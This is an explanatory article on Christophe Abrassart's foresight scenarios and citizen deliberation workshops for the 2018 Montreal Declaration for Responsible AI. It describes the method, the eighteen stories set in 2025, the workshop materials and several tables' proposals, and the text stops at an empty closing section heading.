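# Christophe Abrassart's foresight scenarios and deliberation kits for the Montreal Declaration

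## What was the Montreal Declaration, and what method did Abrassart bring to it?

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a statement of ethical principles for AI. The Université de Montréal issued it in December 2018, after a year of what it called co-construction, in which citizens, experts and stakeholders such as unions, companies and professional bodies helped revise a first list of principles and propose measures for Quebec. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac and Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, led the work as scientific co-directors. Abrassart brought methods from participatory design and from strategic foresight, the study of several possible futures to choose actions now. Workshop participants read short stories about AI in the Quebec of 2025, discussed the ethical problems they found, and worked back to recommendations for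 2018-2020.

### From seven principles to ten

The project began in public at a forum in Montreal on 2 and 3 November 2017, which the university organised with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funders. On the closing day the organisers presented a preliminary Declaration. A committee of nine had written it, among them Dilhac, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the American moral philosopher Peter Railton. Abrassart was not a member. The seven principles, as they stand in Université de Montréal's *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2018), the interim report of June 2018, come to this:

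| Principle | What the development of AI should do |
|---|---|
| Well-being | Aim ultimately at the well-being of all sentient beings |
| Autonomy | Favour the autonomy of all human beings and keep that of computer systems under responsible control |
| Justice | Promote justice and seek to eliminate discrimination, for instance by gender, age, disability, origin or religion |
| Privacy | Guarantee privacy, and let users see their personal data and the kinds of information an algorithm uses |
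| Knowledge | Promote critical thinking and guard against propaganda and manipulation |
| Democracy | Favour informed participation in public life, cooperation and democratic debate |
| Responsibility | Have those who develop AI take responsibility by working against its risks |

The committee deliberately kept the wording simple and consensual so that the public could interpret and complete it. The wording was too general to help a school board decide, for example, whether to buy software that tracks pupils' attention, so the workshops had to supply that kind of detail. The workshops' second task was to draft recommendations for regulating AI research and its industrial uses. The organisers thought these recommendations were as important as the principles.

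Lists of AI principles already existed. For example, more than 1,200 researchers had signed a list of 23 after a three-day conference at Asilomar. The Université de Montréal thought its own effort was distinctive because of the public participation, the scale of that participation and the use of foresight.

Between February and May 2018, the organisers held three-hour citizen cafés in public libraries and two full-day sessions, one in Montreal and one in Quebec City. The interim report gives totals of about fifteen workshops and more than 500 participants. Dilhac and Abrassart (2018) give the same totals in *Démarche et méthodologie*, the first part of the final report, but for a longer period, February to October, which includes an additional workshop, held in Paris, so the figures are evidently rounded. The final text, Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development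 of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), appeared in December with ten principles instead of seven.

### Abrassart's part in the work

Abrassart teaches at the university's School of Design and co-directs the Lab Ville Prospective (roughly, "city foresight lab"), a research group in its Faculty of Planning. The lab usually studies cities, and AI was only one application of his method. In *Fabriquer la ville de demain par le projet exploratoire*, a talk on urban planning, Lavoie, Abrassart and Scherrer (2019) looked to innovation processes in industry for ways to close the gap between the challenges cities will face and the tools planners now have. In *La prospective stratégique pour imaginer les transitions socio-écologiques*, Abrassart (2022) addressed the gap between the cuts in greenhouse gases that governments intend and those the climate requires.

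The closest precedent for the Declaration workshops was a project for Montreal's public libraries. In late 2013 the city's library service asked Groupe Design et société, a research group at the School of Design, to help plan its new and renovated branches through codesign, in which professionals design jointly with the people affected. Abrassart, Gauthier and colleagues (2015) describe two of the resulting workshop days in *Le design social*. At Pierrefonds, in April 2014, about thirty librarians, architects, game designers and local representatives looked for ways to make a future library more playful. Each of five teams worked from a filmed portrait of a real resident. One team, whose resident was a keen reader of modest means, devised a "discovery generator" for her or him that would project trails of related books, films and records on the entrance hall wall.

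The day at Villeray, in June 2014, was even closer to what the Declaration team would later do. The organisers had written three starting fictions about the future branch: a rooftop garden with a lending service for tools and seeds, a café with shared workspaces, and a stage for amateur know-how. They gave each fiction to two teams so that the teams would have something to disagree about in the plenary session. The teams presented their ideas as the front page of a local newspaper dated June 2018. Abrassart and the designer Sébastien Proulx prepared and ran a third day that September, described in Ville de Montréal's report, *Journée de co-design de la bibliothèque de Pointe-Saint-Charles*.

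The 2015 article already includes most of the later procedure: introductory talks to even out what participants know, a fiction prepared in advance, work in small teams, a newspaper from the near future, and a plenary. It also contains an early idea of the step that the Declaration added. In a footnote, Abrassart and colleagues remark that sociologists of technology had treated existing public controversies as a way of learning, but had not proposed inventing scenarios of new ones. The 2018 workshops can fairly be described as inventing controversies about AI that had not yet broken out.

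It is harder to tell how much of this was Abrassart's own work. Dilhac and Abrassart credit the codesign method to a group, the Lab Ville Prospective, and their diagram of the foresight process carries the lab's name. The library work came from a different group and had four authors, including the librarian and scholar Marie D. Martel, who later contributed to the Declaration as well. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* lists Abrassart as leader of "Citizen Deliberation and Co-construction" and Dilhac as leader of the committee that developed the Declaration itself. The two directed the interim report together, with Nathalie Voarino, a doctoral candidate in bioethics, as scientific coordinator.

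Nine people wrote the scenarios: Abrassart, Dilhac, Voarino, Valentine Crosset, Martin Gibert, Vincent Mai, Christophe Mondin, Camille Vézy and Alessia Zarzani. Their fields included criminology, robotics, communication and landscape. No source records who wrote any individual scenario, so "Abrassart's scenarios" refers to stories that the team wrote within a framework he brought.

### The detour through 2025

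That framework has three steps. The lab's diagram shows several scenarios fanning out from the present across a "field of possibilities". In the first step, collective exploration, a group uses one of these scenarios to start a debate and identify the ethical issues AI might raise by 2025 in a given sector, such as health or justice. The scenario is not intended as a forecast.

In the next step, retrospection, the group imagines itself in 2025 and decides what Quebec should have put in place in 2018-2020 to reach a desirable future. English-speaking planners call this backcasting. The answers have to be things that somebody could set up. The organisers' examples were a certification scheme for one sector, a new mediating body, a form or a standard, a public policy, and a research programme.

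The last step is collective action, meaning experiments and then deployment. In the diagram, this step ends in a question mark, which is reasonable because a workshop can lead a group through exploration and retrospection but has no power over ministries or companies. Participants came closest to this step when they wrote a newspaper front page dated 2020 announcing their main measure.

The organisers chose 2025 because it falls in the middle of the decade in which they expected AI to spread intensively through society. Dilhac and Abrassart describe the journey to 2025 and back as an imaginative detour, and they take their reason for it from Georges Amar, a French writer on foresight. Amar argued in a 2015 article that people prefer something familiar that works badly to something promising but unfamiliar. The job of foresight is therefore to give the unknown "words, concepts, language",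 so that people can think about it and act on it while it is still unknown. One of the Declaration's stories, for instance, uses the term "digital twin" for a stranger whose biology and health profile match one's own. The term gives people in a library a way to debate a kind of medicine that none of them has encountered.

Words of this sort also steer people's thinking. The organisers recognised this danger, at least in other people's work, and called it paradigm bias, meaning a habitual way of posing a problem that hides other ways of seeing it. Their example was Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare when it is about to crash. This is a version of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills fewer people. Someone who encounters driverless cars only in this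 form will think about crashes and blame, and probably not about who gets to use the street. Dilhac and Abrassart add a second habit, from transport design, of judging a system by speed and distance.

The organisers' own scenario about driverless cars was about sharing the street, with safety barriers that shut cyclists and pedestrians out of certain roads. The Université de Montréal's interim report follows one table of eight citizens who discussed it in a Montreal library. Their priorities were security, justice, and well-being together with autonomy. The organisers point out that debates about driverless cars seldom reach justice, well-being or autonomy, and they count the result as a success against the Moral Machine framing. This is thin evidence, because the organisers picked this table as an illustration, its members already walked and cycled with their families, and the story had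 put the barriers in front of them. The crash dilemma also remained, since the full text ends with a car that has been reset to protect its passenger and injures a protester. The different framing certainly changed the discussion, but the scenario still shaped what the table talked about.

### Why workshops and not a poll

A survey would have been cheaper and could have reached far more people. Dilhac and Abrassart grant that polls give useful information to governments and social scientists. But they argue that questions such as whether one fears that AI will replace judges, or would rather have a human surgeon than a robot, yield intuitive preferences, whereas the organisers wanted reasoned answers and recommendations fit for law and policy. The organisers also wanted democratic legitimacy. The June report described recommendations with "strong" democratic legitimacy, while in the matching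 passage of the final report the process confers "a certain" legitimacy, although the summary at the front keeps the stronger word. The weaker wording suits the evidence better. Discussions among some 500 people who chose to attend can show which arguments hold up, but not how many Quebecers would accept them, which a good poll can measure.

The organisers drew on the "hybrid forum" in designing the meetings. The French sociologists Michel Callon, Pierre Lascoumes and Yannick Barthe had described this format in their 2001 book *Agir dans un monde incertain*. It brings specialists and lay people together over a technical matter whose outcome neither group can foresee. Abrassart and colleagues had explained, when discussing the libraries, that the idea involves criticising research that specialists conduct behind closed doors and the practice of leaving every decision to elected delegates.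 In a hybrid forum, citizens' knowledge from experience counts, and controversy is a useful way to explore a problem. Participants in the Declaration workshops could therefore react to the seven principles, but also develop a scenario further, design a response to a risk, or propose an addition when they found an "orphan issue", one that no principle covered. The driverless-car table, for example, proposed adding security.

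Sceptics of public participation usually object that the public is too ignorant to judge technical questions, or that demagogues will exploit its prejudices. The organisers answered that groups can overcome biases that individuals cannot, if four conditions hold.

- Diversity of viewpoints. Each group should mix social backgrounds, genders, generations and ethnic origins, for the sake of fairness and also because people who see a matter differently improve the discussion. In practice men and women came in nearly equal numbers, but Dilhac and Abrassart report that a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and that the 19-34 age group dominated.
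- Relevant information. People who know nothing about a subject may amplify one another's mistakes, so a briefing has to come before the debate.
- Moderation. Groups tend to drift towards extremes, and one that starts out wary of AI may well end up hostile to it. Besides human facilitators, the organisers proposed to write unexpected events into the scenarios to unsettle such drift.
- Repetition in small groups. A whole society cannot deliberate in one room, and the remedy is to hold many small meetings.

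The last condition rests on a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person independently finds it with a probability above one half. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right rises as the group grows. With a probability of 0.6 each, three people reach a correct majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and 101 people with probability of about 0.98. People who deliberate influence one another, so their answers are no longer independent. Dilhac and Abrassart accept this, but reply that well-run discussion raises each person's competence, which nobody can guarantee in a very large group, and that many separate tables can then make up for the small size of each.

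The reply is only partly right. Separate tables are more independent than one big meeting, but participants who read the same story share a starting point and perhaps its errors. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, and many of the questions discussed had none in this sense. The organisers' own example is a medical application that uses personal data without consent and cures serious illnesses more effectively as a result. Whether to permit it depends on how one weighs well-being against consent. Here the organisers rely on a different and better argument, that such a choice belongs to all members of a democratic society and not to a minority, "even an expert one".

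Experts therefore had a supporting role. Ethicists were to secure good conditions for participation, clarify the issues and tell participants when an argument was mistaken or biased, and why. Computer scientists, lawyers and doctors were to answer factual questions, such as how an algorithm learns to make diagnoses. Dilhac and Abrassart note that experts have biases too, such as too much confidence in predictions about their field. They hoped to reduce these biases, and other participants' deference to experts, by seating experts at the tables as fellow citizens. Ethicists still had considerable influence because they corrected arguments, and experts also had considerable influence after the workshops, when expert committees analysed the proposals and drafted the recommendations. The co-directors maintain that the committees stayed faithful to what participants had proposed, though they also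 write that the Declaration is not simply a transcript of the workshops, since it also drew on online questionnaires, reports and expert round tables.

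## What did the scenarios describe, and how were they built?

Between February and May 2018, workshop participants discussed eighteen stories about AI in Quebec in 2025. Dilhac and Abrassart summarise all of them and print five in full. Each printed story is a few hundred words long and has named characters, a date and an ordinary setting, such as a classroom or a car driving through Montreal.

### An open future

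The organisers set the scenarios seven years ahead, close enough for participants to recognise their own schools, hospitals and streets, but far enough away to include systems that nobody in Quebec was using yet. Université de Montréal describes the stories as examples of how an ethical controversy might break out or grow in a future that remains "very open". They were also a test of the seven principles of the preliminary Declaration.

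The scenarios include conflicting futures, which shows that they were not meant as forecasts. In one of the two stories about driverless cars, people in Montreal still own the cars. In the other, the cars have become a shared service and an AI decides who gets one first.

Dilhac and Abrassart give two further reasons for inventing situations instead of extrapolating trends. The first is that a strange situation makes the familiar one easier to examine. They quote the historian Michel de Certeau, who wrote that the future addresses the present "in the mode of otherness". The second comes from design, where "fixation" means being unable to get past the first solution that comes to mind. An unfamiliar object in a story may help people overcome it.

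The organisers could see this openness more easily than a participant could. Each table worked on one story, and the organisers of the citizen cafés kept people at the same table throughout, rather than having them move around as in an ordinary "world café", to allow deeper discussion. As a result, a participant explored one future closely and heard about the others only in the opening talk and the closing plenary.

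### The recipe

The writers built every scenario from four elements: a problem in one sector, a user's experience in 2025, a learning system with its data and at least one AI technique, and ethical and social issues.

The techniques are three common kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, a system learns from past cases whose outcome people already know. In unsupervised learning it looks for patterns without such answers, for instance by clustering, which sorts people into groups with similar members. In reinforcement learning it tries out actions and comes to prefer those that earn the most reward. For the five stories printed in full, the organisers set out the recipe as follows:

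| Story | Problem in the sector | AI technique | Example issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twins (health) | Preventive medicine personalised through similar profiles | Clustering by unsupervised learning | Privacy: confidentiality of data |
| Driverless car (smart city) | Safety and sharing the street | Supervised and reinforcement learning, for vision and decisions | Justice: fair sharing of public space |
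| AlterEgo (education) | Personalised learning at school | Supervised learning for pupils' concentration, reinforcement learning for sequences of homework | Privacy: confidentiality of pupils' data |
| Conditional release (justice) | A judge's decision under uncertainty | Supervised learning on past cases of reoffending | Autonomy and critical knowledge in decision-making |
| Responsible restructuring (work) | Managing changes in jobs early and responsibly | Any AI that brings changes to companies and public bodies | Justice: fair sharing of productivity gains |

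The table has no column for the user's experience because that experience is the plot. Once the writers had named a technique, they had to decide what data the system would need and who would supply them. Naming a technique also kept the stories realistic. All the techniques named in the table existed in 2018, and none of the five plots depends on a machine with a mind of its own. The restructuring story departs from this method by listing "any AI" instead of a specific technique. It is about what happens to jobs once a company has bought the technology.

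The example issue often differs from the one a reader notices first. For AlterEgo, the organisers listed the confidentiality of pupils' data, but in their one-line summary of the story they asked whether the teacher still has her full professional autonomy. For the digital twins, they again listed confidentiality, but in the summary they asked whether the main character should see a doctor. Participants at a table therefore had more than one issue to discuss in a story, even before they added their own.

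### Eighteen situations in 2025

The organisers' list has nineteen lines because the carbon-score story appears twice, under the city and under work. The table below counts it only under the city.

| Theme | Story | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Digital twins | Olivier learns that one of his 126 health twins has depression |
| | Discriminatory insurance | Olivier's insurer uses his personal data to ask him to change his way of life |
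| | Vigilo | A companion robot regularly reports predictions about 80-year-old Soline's health to her family |
| | Hospital treatment | An experienced doctor and an algorithm partly disagree about a diagnosis |
| Smart city and connected objects | Driverless cars, sharing the street | Safety barriers along the faster routes set off a dispute over the street |
| | Driverless cars, rationed use | An AI ranks people's access to shared cars so as to maximise the city's predicted economic growth |
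| | Smart fridge | A fridge nudges a family towards healthier food, and the family and its insurer have to share the gains |
| | Carbon score | A system monitors and guides a family's consumption to limit harm to the environment |
| | Smart toy | A child has a toy whose loyalty may not be that of a friend |
| Education | AlterEgo | An AI personalises pupils' exercises and advises their teacher |
| | AlterEgo2 | An AI steers pupils towards occupations in which their school records predict success |
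| | Nao | An AI helps a lecturer prepare a talk and updates it as the students react |
| Policing and justice | Preventive arrest | Police arrest Alexandre, whom combined data mark as a possible risk, after he behaves oddly in public |
| | Conditional release | A judge orders probation against an algorithm's recommendation |
| Work | Workplace atmosphere | A human resources department mines data to bring employees into line with its idea of a good atmosphere |
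| | Recruitment | An AI analyses a video of every job applicant in order to remove prejudice |
| | Responsible restructuring | A logistics company needs AI to stay competitive but wants to treat its staff responsibly |
| | Training committee | Representatives of a company's collaborative robots join the committee on vocational training |

Eight of the organisers' eighteen summaries end in a question. Some of the questions concern one person, such as whether Olivier can refuse his insurer's request without suffering for it, while others concern a whole society. In the recruitment summary, for example, the question is whether neutral hiring is real and also whether it is desirable, so participants could object to the system even if it worked. The hospital and probation stories set a professional's judgment against a machine's. The fridge, the insurer and the carbon score work through incentives,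 and it is hard to say when encouragement becomes pressure.

Université de Montréal's English summary gives more detail on two of the stories that the organisers did not print in full. Vigilo follows the progress of Soline's dementia, prepares her pills and talks with her. Her family can look up every interaction at any time and finds this very reassuring. One table asked whether relatives and medical staff would still be responsible for her, and whether Soline really wanted her family to know everything. The published example of this table's proposals was public research on open-source algorithms, which would lower costs and encourage sharing. That might give more people access to a Vigilo, but it would do little to protect Soline's privacy.

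In the fridge story, a couple's kitchen appliance plans the week's menu using data from their refrigerator, watches and phones. Their health insurer receives the figures on sleep, energy use and fat. Participants asked whether premiums would rise on the day the family had burgers and fries, and proposed a revised Consumer Protection Act and a right to configure connected objects.

Two philosophy students, Pauline Noiseau and Xavier Boileau, ran two-hour discussions in places other than the libraries, using very short scenarios. At the Maison d'Haïti on 25 April 2018, secondary-school pupils and retired people from the Saint-Michel neighbourhood discussed the same story. Its plot included insurance and data, but the participants themselves brought up cooking as something people do for one another, with a "touch of love" that a machine might take away. Université de Montréal notes that this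 had not come up in its other discussions of the scenario.

### Olivier and his 126 twins

In one scenario, set on 10 March 2025, Olivier gets a phone notification that one of his digital twins, a stranger who matches him in biology and health, has just been diagnosed with depression. Health Canada, the federal health department, has collected all of Olivier's health data since December 2023. It gets some of the data from his phone, such as his daily steps and hours of sleep, and buys data from his social media posts from Alphabet and Baidu. It combines these with his medical history and genetic predispositions. A "global health cloud" run by the World Health Organization then compares him with everyone else.

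The algorithm advises Olivier to go to a mental health centre for preventive treatment, work less than 40 hours a week, and exercise more. He ignores all three recommendations because he is working on a contract that could make his career. Over the following months, he learns that 25 of his twins have received a similar diagnosis.

The dilemma comes from the change from one twin diagnosed with depression to 25. One case among 126 is less than 1%, and depression is common enough that Olivier can reasonably dismiss it. With 25 cases the share is about 20%, which is much harder to ignore, though four out of five of his twins still have no such diagnosis. The scenario does not include the rate of depression outside the group, so a reader cannot work out how much extra risk Olivier runs. Participants had to decide what a person should do with such a number, and whether anyone else, such as an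 employer or an insurer, should ever see it.

The writers also left two problems implicit: nobody asks Olivier for his consent, and the notification that warns him also reveals a stranger's illness, even if it does not name the person. Because Health Canada's collection began in December 2023, participants working back from 2025 could pick out a moment when Quebecers might have demanded conditions.

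### Carmen's classroom

AlterEgo is the gentlest of the five printed stories. On 28 August 2025, Carmen, a sixth-grade teacher, welcomes her pupils and their parents to a pilot school. The year before, she noticed very late that Samuel, a disruptive boy, was having trouble learning. She attributed his low marks to a possible attention deficit disorder, and the conversation with his parents went badly.

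This year the pupils wear electronic bracelets and work on connected tablets. AlterEgo uses these devices to detect stress and lapses of attention in real time, and to identify pupils who do not understand a text from changes in their reading speed. It can suggest dropping parts of a lesson that do not work or giving a pupil a particular series of exercises. At the end of the day Carmen studies its recommendations and each child's profile. AlterEgo records its first data while the children play with the bracelets and ask it who its favourite singer is.

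Nothing goes wrong in the scenario, but the writers hint at trouble through small remarks. Carmen announces an end to exam stress because assessment is now almost continuous. She then reassures some doubtful parents that there will still be exams and that the continuous assessment is "for the moment" only an additional indication. A father asks whether AlterEgo marks the exams as well. Carmen never answers him, but smiles and jokes that she could use AlterEgo to look after her own two children on evenings when she has to work.

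This makes a good discussion piece because the benefit is real, as Samuel would probably have got help sooner. According to the Université de Montréal's English summary, participants at one table asked how long data on the pupils had been collected, who had access to it, and whether a child would have to live with "his profile" throughout school. They proposed training in digital literacy for professionals, pupils and parents. However, the story takes for granted that the bracelet detects inattention, and no one mentions a false alarm. Participants who accepted this premise could debate who should see a measurement of attention without asking whether a bracelet can measure it.

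### Sylvia's sentence

Sylvia, who is 29, finds out that Jean, her partner of ten years, has cheated on her. In revenge, she hacks his connected fridge, which sends his grocery list to a shop, and deletes his severe peanut allergy from its settings. Jean eats a ready-made dish containing a small amount of peanut, has trouble breathing and ends up in hospital.

At her trial, an algorithm calculates an 80% chance that she will reoffend within two years and recommends two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It uses the fixed facts of her age at her first offence and her record of hacking her mother's pill dispenser at 18 and the neighbourhood's surveillance cameras at 25. It also uses things that can change, such as her job, the company she keeps, her love life, her family relations and the remorse she has expressed. It then compares her with many similar cases.

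The judge could instead choose a new rehabilitation programme that would give Sylvia two and a half years of individual supervision, require her to find legal work and put her hacking skills to use in cybersecurity. The algorithm cannot assess the programme because there is no past data on it. The judge, who favours social innovation, chooses the programme. The organisers titled the story "conditional release", but the judge orders probation in place of prison.

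The 80% figure is based on people with records like Sylvia's who received the sentences courts used in the past. The judge needs to know how likely she is to reoffend if she enters the programme, and past cases can't show that. If judges always followed the algorithm's recommendation, nobody would enter the programme and there would never be any data on it, so a judge who departs from the recommendation also produces knowledge that can be used for later defendants.

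There is also a case on the other side, since Sylvia's revenge could have killed Jean, her offences follow a pattern, and a liking for social innovation is not evidence that a programme works. The writers do not reveal whether she reoffends, so participants had to assess the decision on what the judge knew at the time. They could also object to an earlier step, because the writers do not explain how the algorithm gets from predicting the probability of reoffending to a punishment of two years in prison.

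### Three stories for Paris

The organisers had acknowledged in June that the winter stories barely touched on the environment, democracy, propaganda and the media. They took up these themes at a workshop for 26 people in Paris on 9 October 2018, held with the Canadian embassy and two other Canadian institutions there. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (2018) presents the three Paris scenarios as a new angle, though two rework winter stories.

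The workplace story is a fuller version of the one about a good atmosphere at work. Pierre-André, three weeks into a job at a law firm, learns that a system called AmbIA+ analyses all emails, calls and remarks in meetings. Marco, from human resources, assures him that there are no sanctions. But the system has recorded that Pierre-André repeated himself in a meeting and was inactive on the network for several hours, when he had been working with a pencil on a paper copy. The participants who discussed this story did not trust Marco's assurance. Their front page announced the first employee to lose a job because of AI, a case before the labour court and a coming law. They also said they had talked mostly about harms and that the benefits deserved a separate discussion.

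The carbon story, called a "social score" in the winter list, became an "environmental score" in Paris. In the story, European cities give residents a target of four tonnes of carbon a year, list carbon emissions alongside prices in euros, and reward those who meet the target with free services. Ive and Charles, a Paris couple, see scallops flown in from Peru listed at €12 and 22 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram, and fresh ones from Brittany at €22.50 and a quarter of a kilogram. They eat less meat, insulate their home and save money, and then look at flights to Cuba for Christmas. A message warns them of the rebound effect, in which people spend their savings from efficiency on more consumption and so cancel the gain.

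The eight people who discussed this story worried that rich people would buy their way out through carbon offsets and that local efforts outside the market would become invisible. They proposed an independent consumer protector, audits, help for people on low incomes, and a charge that would rise with each extra tonne. The group had begun by asking whether anyone could protect a family's purchase history, but on their front page they celebrated a law that obliged people to make personal data public so that an association could check the system for bias. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable praises the group's institutional creativity but does not comment on this reversal.

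The election story is the only one without a winter counterpart, and it is set in 2022 instead of 2025. A fake video shows the French president, who is seeking re-election, telling the head of an employers' federation that he will protect firms that hire undocumented workers at low wages. A foreign agency made the video with generative adversarial networks, a technique in which one neural network produces images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The story credits the technique to researchers at the Université de Montréal, the organisers' own university. Two media outlets spread the video and apologise, and the authorities ban it, but it stays online abroad. The president drops seven points in three weeks. A month before the vote, Dominique B., who directs a state agency for the integrity of information, has to come up with a plan.

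Seven researchers, experts and students discussed her problem and made five proposals:

- a certification authority, independent of government, that would set journalistic standards and label news red, yellow or green;
- open-source tools for detecting fakes, for example a phone app;
- a law guaranteeing net neutrality, so that everyone has equal access to information;
- school programmes and adult courses in critical thinking;
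- an annual-style public event, the citizens' day of responsible AI, which became their front-page story.

The group preferred professional standards to legal restrictions on what people may publish, because it feared for freedom of expression. It also wanted the labels kept simple, since a party could exploit a more ambitious rating system against its opponents. These precautions are sensible but slow. Participants agreed that someone should stop a fake quickly and answer it with a verified version, but none of the five proposals provides a way to do so, and Dominique B. would still have had no plan for the month available.

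## How did the workshops and kits lead from a story to a recommendation?

After reading its story, each group worked in three rounds, first on ethical problems, then on measures for 2018-2020, and finally on the front page. Université de Montréal points out that the nature of the ideas changed along the way. A first note was one person's hunch, an idea that came out of the discussion had reasons behind it, and an idea on the group's poster had also been selected by ranking.

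### Notes, dots and a poster

The organisers used a small set of materials:

- An introductory talk on how AI works, the ethical problems it raises and the plan for the session. One example was Melody, a medical chatbot that offers diagnoses on a phone. The speakers used it to show how words such as autonomy, responsibility and justice help people sort out a problem, for instance who is to blame for a wrong diagnosis.
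- A scenario, to give the group a shared situation and start the debate.
- A participant booklet with the Declaration's principles, a glossary and examples of policy instruments, so that people had this information at hand while they talked.
- Sticky notes, on which participants wrote their own ideas before the group discussed them.
- Coloured dots, which participants stuck on clusters of notes to vote for priorities.
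- A summary poster for the priority issues, the measures and the front page. It paced the session and gave the facilitators something to report from in the plenary.
- A facilitator to lead the discussion. Students and professionals did this work and took the notes, and facilitators shared what they had learned from one event to the next.

The organisers ran these materials in two formats, a citizen café in a public library and a full co-construction day. The standard programmes compare as follows:

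| Stage | Citizen café | Co-construction day |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome and coffee | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Introductory talks | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Group work on ethical issues in 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Plenary on those issues | None | 1 hour |
| Group work on measures | About 1 hour, for the front page | 1 hour 15 minutes, for recommendations |
| Closing plenary | 30 minutes | 1 hour, then 30 minutes of closing remarks |

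Café groups were meant to go straight from ethical issues to the front page, and the full-day programme had no front page. But the two groups whose work the organisers describe in detail, one from each format, both did all three rounds.

The plenary before lunch was probably the most useful extra in the full-day workshops, because it let people hear the other groups' issues before they drafted their own recommendations. In the library workshops, people heard those issues only after finishing their recommendations. The organisers kept each participant at one table, so ideas could not spread from group to group as they do in a world café, where a host tells newcomers what the last group said.

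Someone could also attend both formats. The organisers held a full-day session at the Musée de la civilisation in Quebec City on 6 April 2018 and a café at the city's Paul-Aimé-Paiement library the next day, according to the Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*.

### The crash that the summary leaves out

In the organisers' summary of the driverless-car story, the cars travel at 50 km/h in reserved lanes behind safety barriers and at 25 km/h elsewhere. The summary ends with campaigners for walking and cycling disrupting the reserved lanes, knowing that the cars have an "altruistic" setting that protects people outside the car.

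The full text goes on to describe a crash. Samia, a massage therapist, likes the slow cars because her cat roams the neighbourhood. She also approves of the altruistic setting, which puts the interests of the greatest number ahead of the passenger's. Her husband Robin, a computer scientist, has secretly changed her car's setting to "selfish" out of love for her. One October morning, a protester, Laurène, crosses the barrier and throws herself in front of Samia's car, counting on it to spare her, but it doesn't react as she expects. Technicians at the traffic control centre also fail to cut its speed from 50 to 10 km/h, and Laurène is severely injured.

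This problem differs from the Moral Machine puzzle because the blame is shared by Robin, Laurène, the technicians and perhaps whoever built a car that its owner's husband could reset. Samia, the only person in the car, has done nothing wrong.

The eight citizens at the library table seem to have been thinking of this ending. One asked who was responsible for "the accident", and another asked whether someone could hack whole fleets of vehicles. Other questions were about the city, such as whether roads in poor neighbourhoods would be laid out the same way as roads in rich ones, and whether only the better-off would enjoy smooth traffic. The group also discussed how the cars' algorithms were set and how people might tamper with them.

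After about 45 minutes, the participants voted with their dots and arrived at three priority issues:

- security, because a centralised system keeps traffic flowing but is easy to hack;
- justice, because cars might have different settings for different social classes, such as "VIP" settings;
- well-being and autonomy, because people might lose spontaneity and freedom of movement while the system tracks their location.

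They then made six proposals, of which the organisers printed three: training in collective vigilance, modelled on the driving licence; a committee of several parties with real power to decide about incidents and injustices; and a review of the city's development plan during the transition.

The front page of the *Gazette de l'IA responsable* of 13 March 2020 announced the "first autonomous mobility literacy workshop". Quebec's public libraries would teach people about vigilance, sharing the street, the regulations and the setting of algorithms. They would also offer trial sessions and explain how to get involved in the city's decision-making committee.

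The organisers regard this as progress because the group combined its proposals and widened the subject from cars to mobility. But a library course does little to protect a traffic system from hacking, which was the group's first priority. The committee, the only one of the three proposals with power over the cars, was reduced to a topic on the syllabus. Meeting in a library may also have influenced the result. The organisers had chosen libraries because they expected them to have a key role in the responsible deployment of AI.

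### A logistics firm and an interministerial committee

One table at the full day in Montreal discussed the restructuring story. Nearly ten researchers and experts sat there, including some who studied changes in work or corporate responsibility and one who worked for a union. A citizen who had already attended a library workshop joined them.

In the story, Zéro Carbone Logistique is a green logistics company with 3,000 employees in Montreal. An audit recommends heavy investment in AI and robots to sort parcels, drive electric trucks and handle files. The company could then cut 1,000 jobs, and another 1,000 would change to involve working alongside robots.

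Nabila, one of the founders, wants to set up a data-processing business with a web giant, which could employ many of the 1,000. Jean-Raymond, the union representative, objects that such businesses underpay people to label data for 15 hours a day, and he prefers a cooperative. The web giant is ready to invest immediately, and the company's investors are pressing for this option. Nabila and Jean-Raymond had raised the problem several times since 2023. They would have liked advice from a public service but did not know whom to ask, and now it is too late.

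In the morning the group discussed much more than job losses. Some participants asked whether workers could refuse to hand over their know-how when a company wanted to turn it into data for automation. Others asked whether productivity gains would pay for the transition if companies avoided tax. The dot votes were spread too evenly to settle the priorities, so the group combined its ideas into three issues: the concentration of power in the web giants, a sense of inevitability and urgency that crowds out informed debate, and who should be responsible for the transition.

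The whole plot depends on a deadline. These participants treated the lack of time as a political problem in itself, since people who have to adapt quickly can't debate what they are adapting to. Accepting the plot as given would have meant choosing between Nabila's plan and Jean-Raymond's. The participants were specialists and had a full day, which probably made it easier to question the premise.

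In the afternoon, participants made more than ten proposals. One was an insurance fund, modelled on Quebec's parental insurance scheme, that would let people retrain. They also proposed steering investment towards responsible AI, as socially responsible funds do in other fields, and updating professional courses faster.

Their front page, of 18 February 2020, announced the first measures of a joint interministerial committee on the responsible digital transition. The committee was starting four programmes:

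- a digital insurance fund of 2 billion dollars, paid for out of productivity gains due to AI;
- an agreement with all universities and cégeps, Quebec's public colleges, to renew their courses faster;
- support for cooperatives of self-employed workers;
- a digital literacy fund of 10 billion dollars over five years.

Two parts of this answer were already in the story. The committee provides the public body that Nabila and Jean-Raymond could not find, and the cooperatives are close to Jean-Raymond's plan. The group came up with the insurance fund, which is the most original of the four parts, but financing it depends on someone working out which productivity gains are due to AI and then collecting the money. The participants had raised the collection problem that morning.

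The organisers intended the front page to make people consider the time and organisation that collective action takes, but it probably did not do so here. The group wrote that the committee was created on 14 March 2018, as a result of the co-construction day itself, and that it "quickly got to work". A front page is a good way to make a group choose and explain one measure. But this one was an announcement that mentioned no opponents or delays, and the group did not have to say who would pay for the literacy fund.

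Still, the organisers took the idea of a committee seriously enough to consider how it might fit into Quebec's government. They named three existing ministerial strategies that dealt with the digital transition but not with the social effects of AI, and suggested which existing bodies might create the committee together.

### The promised kit and the later guides

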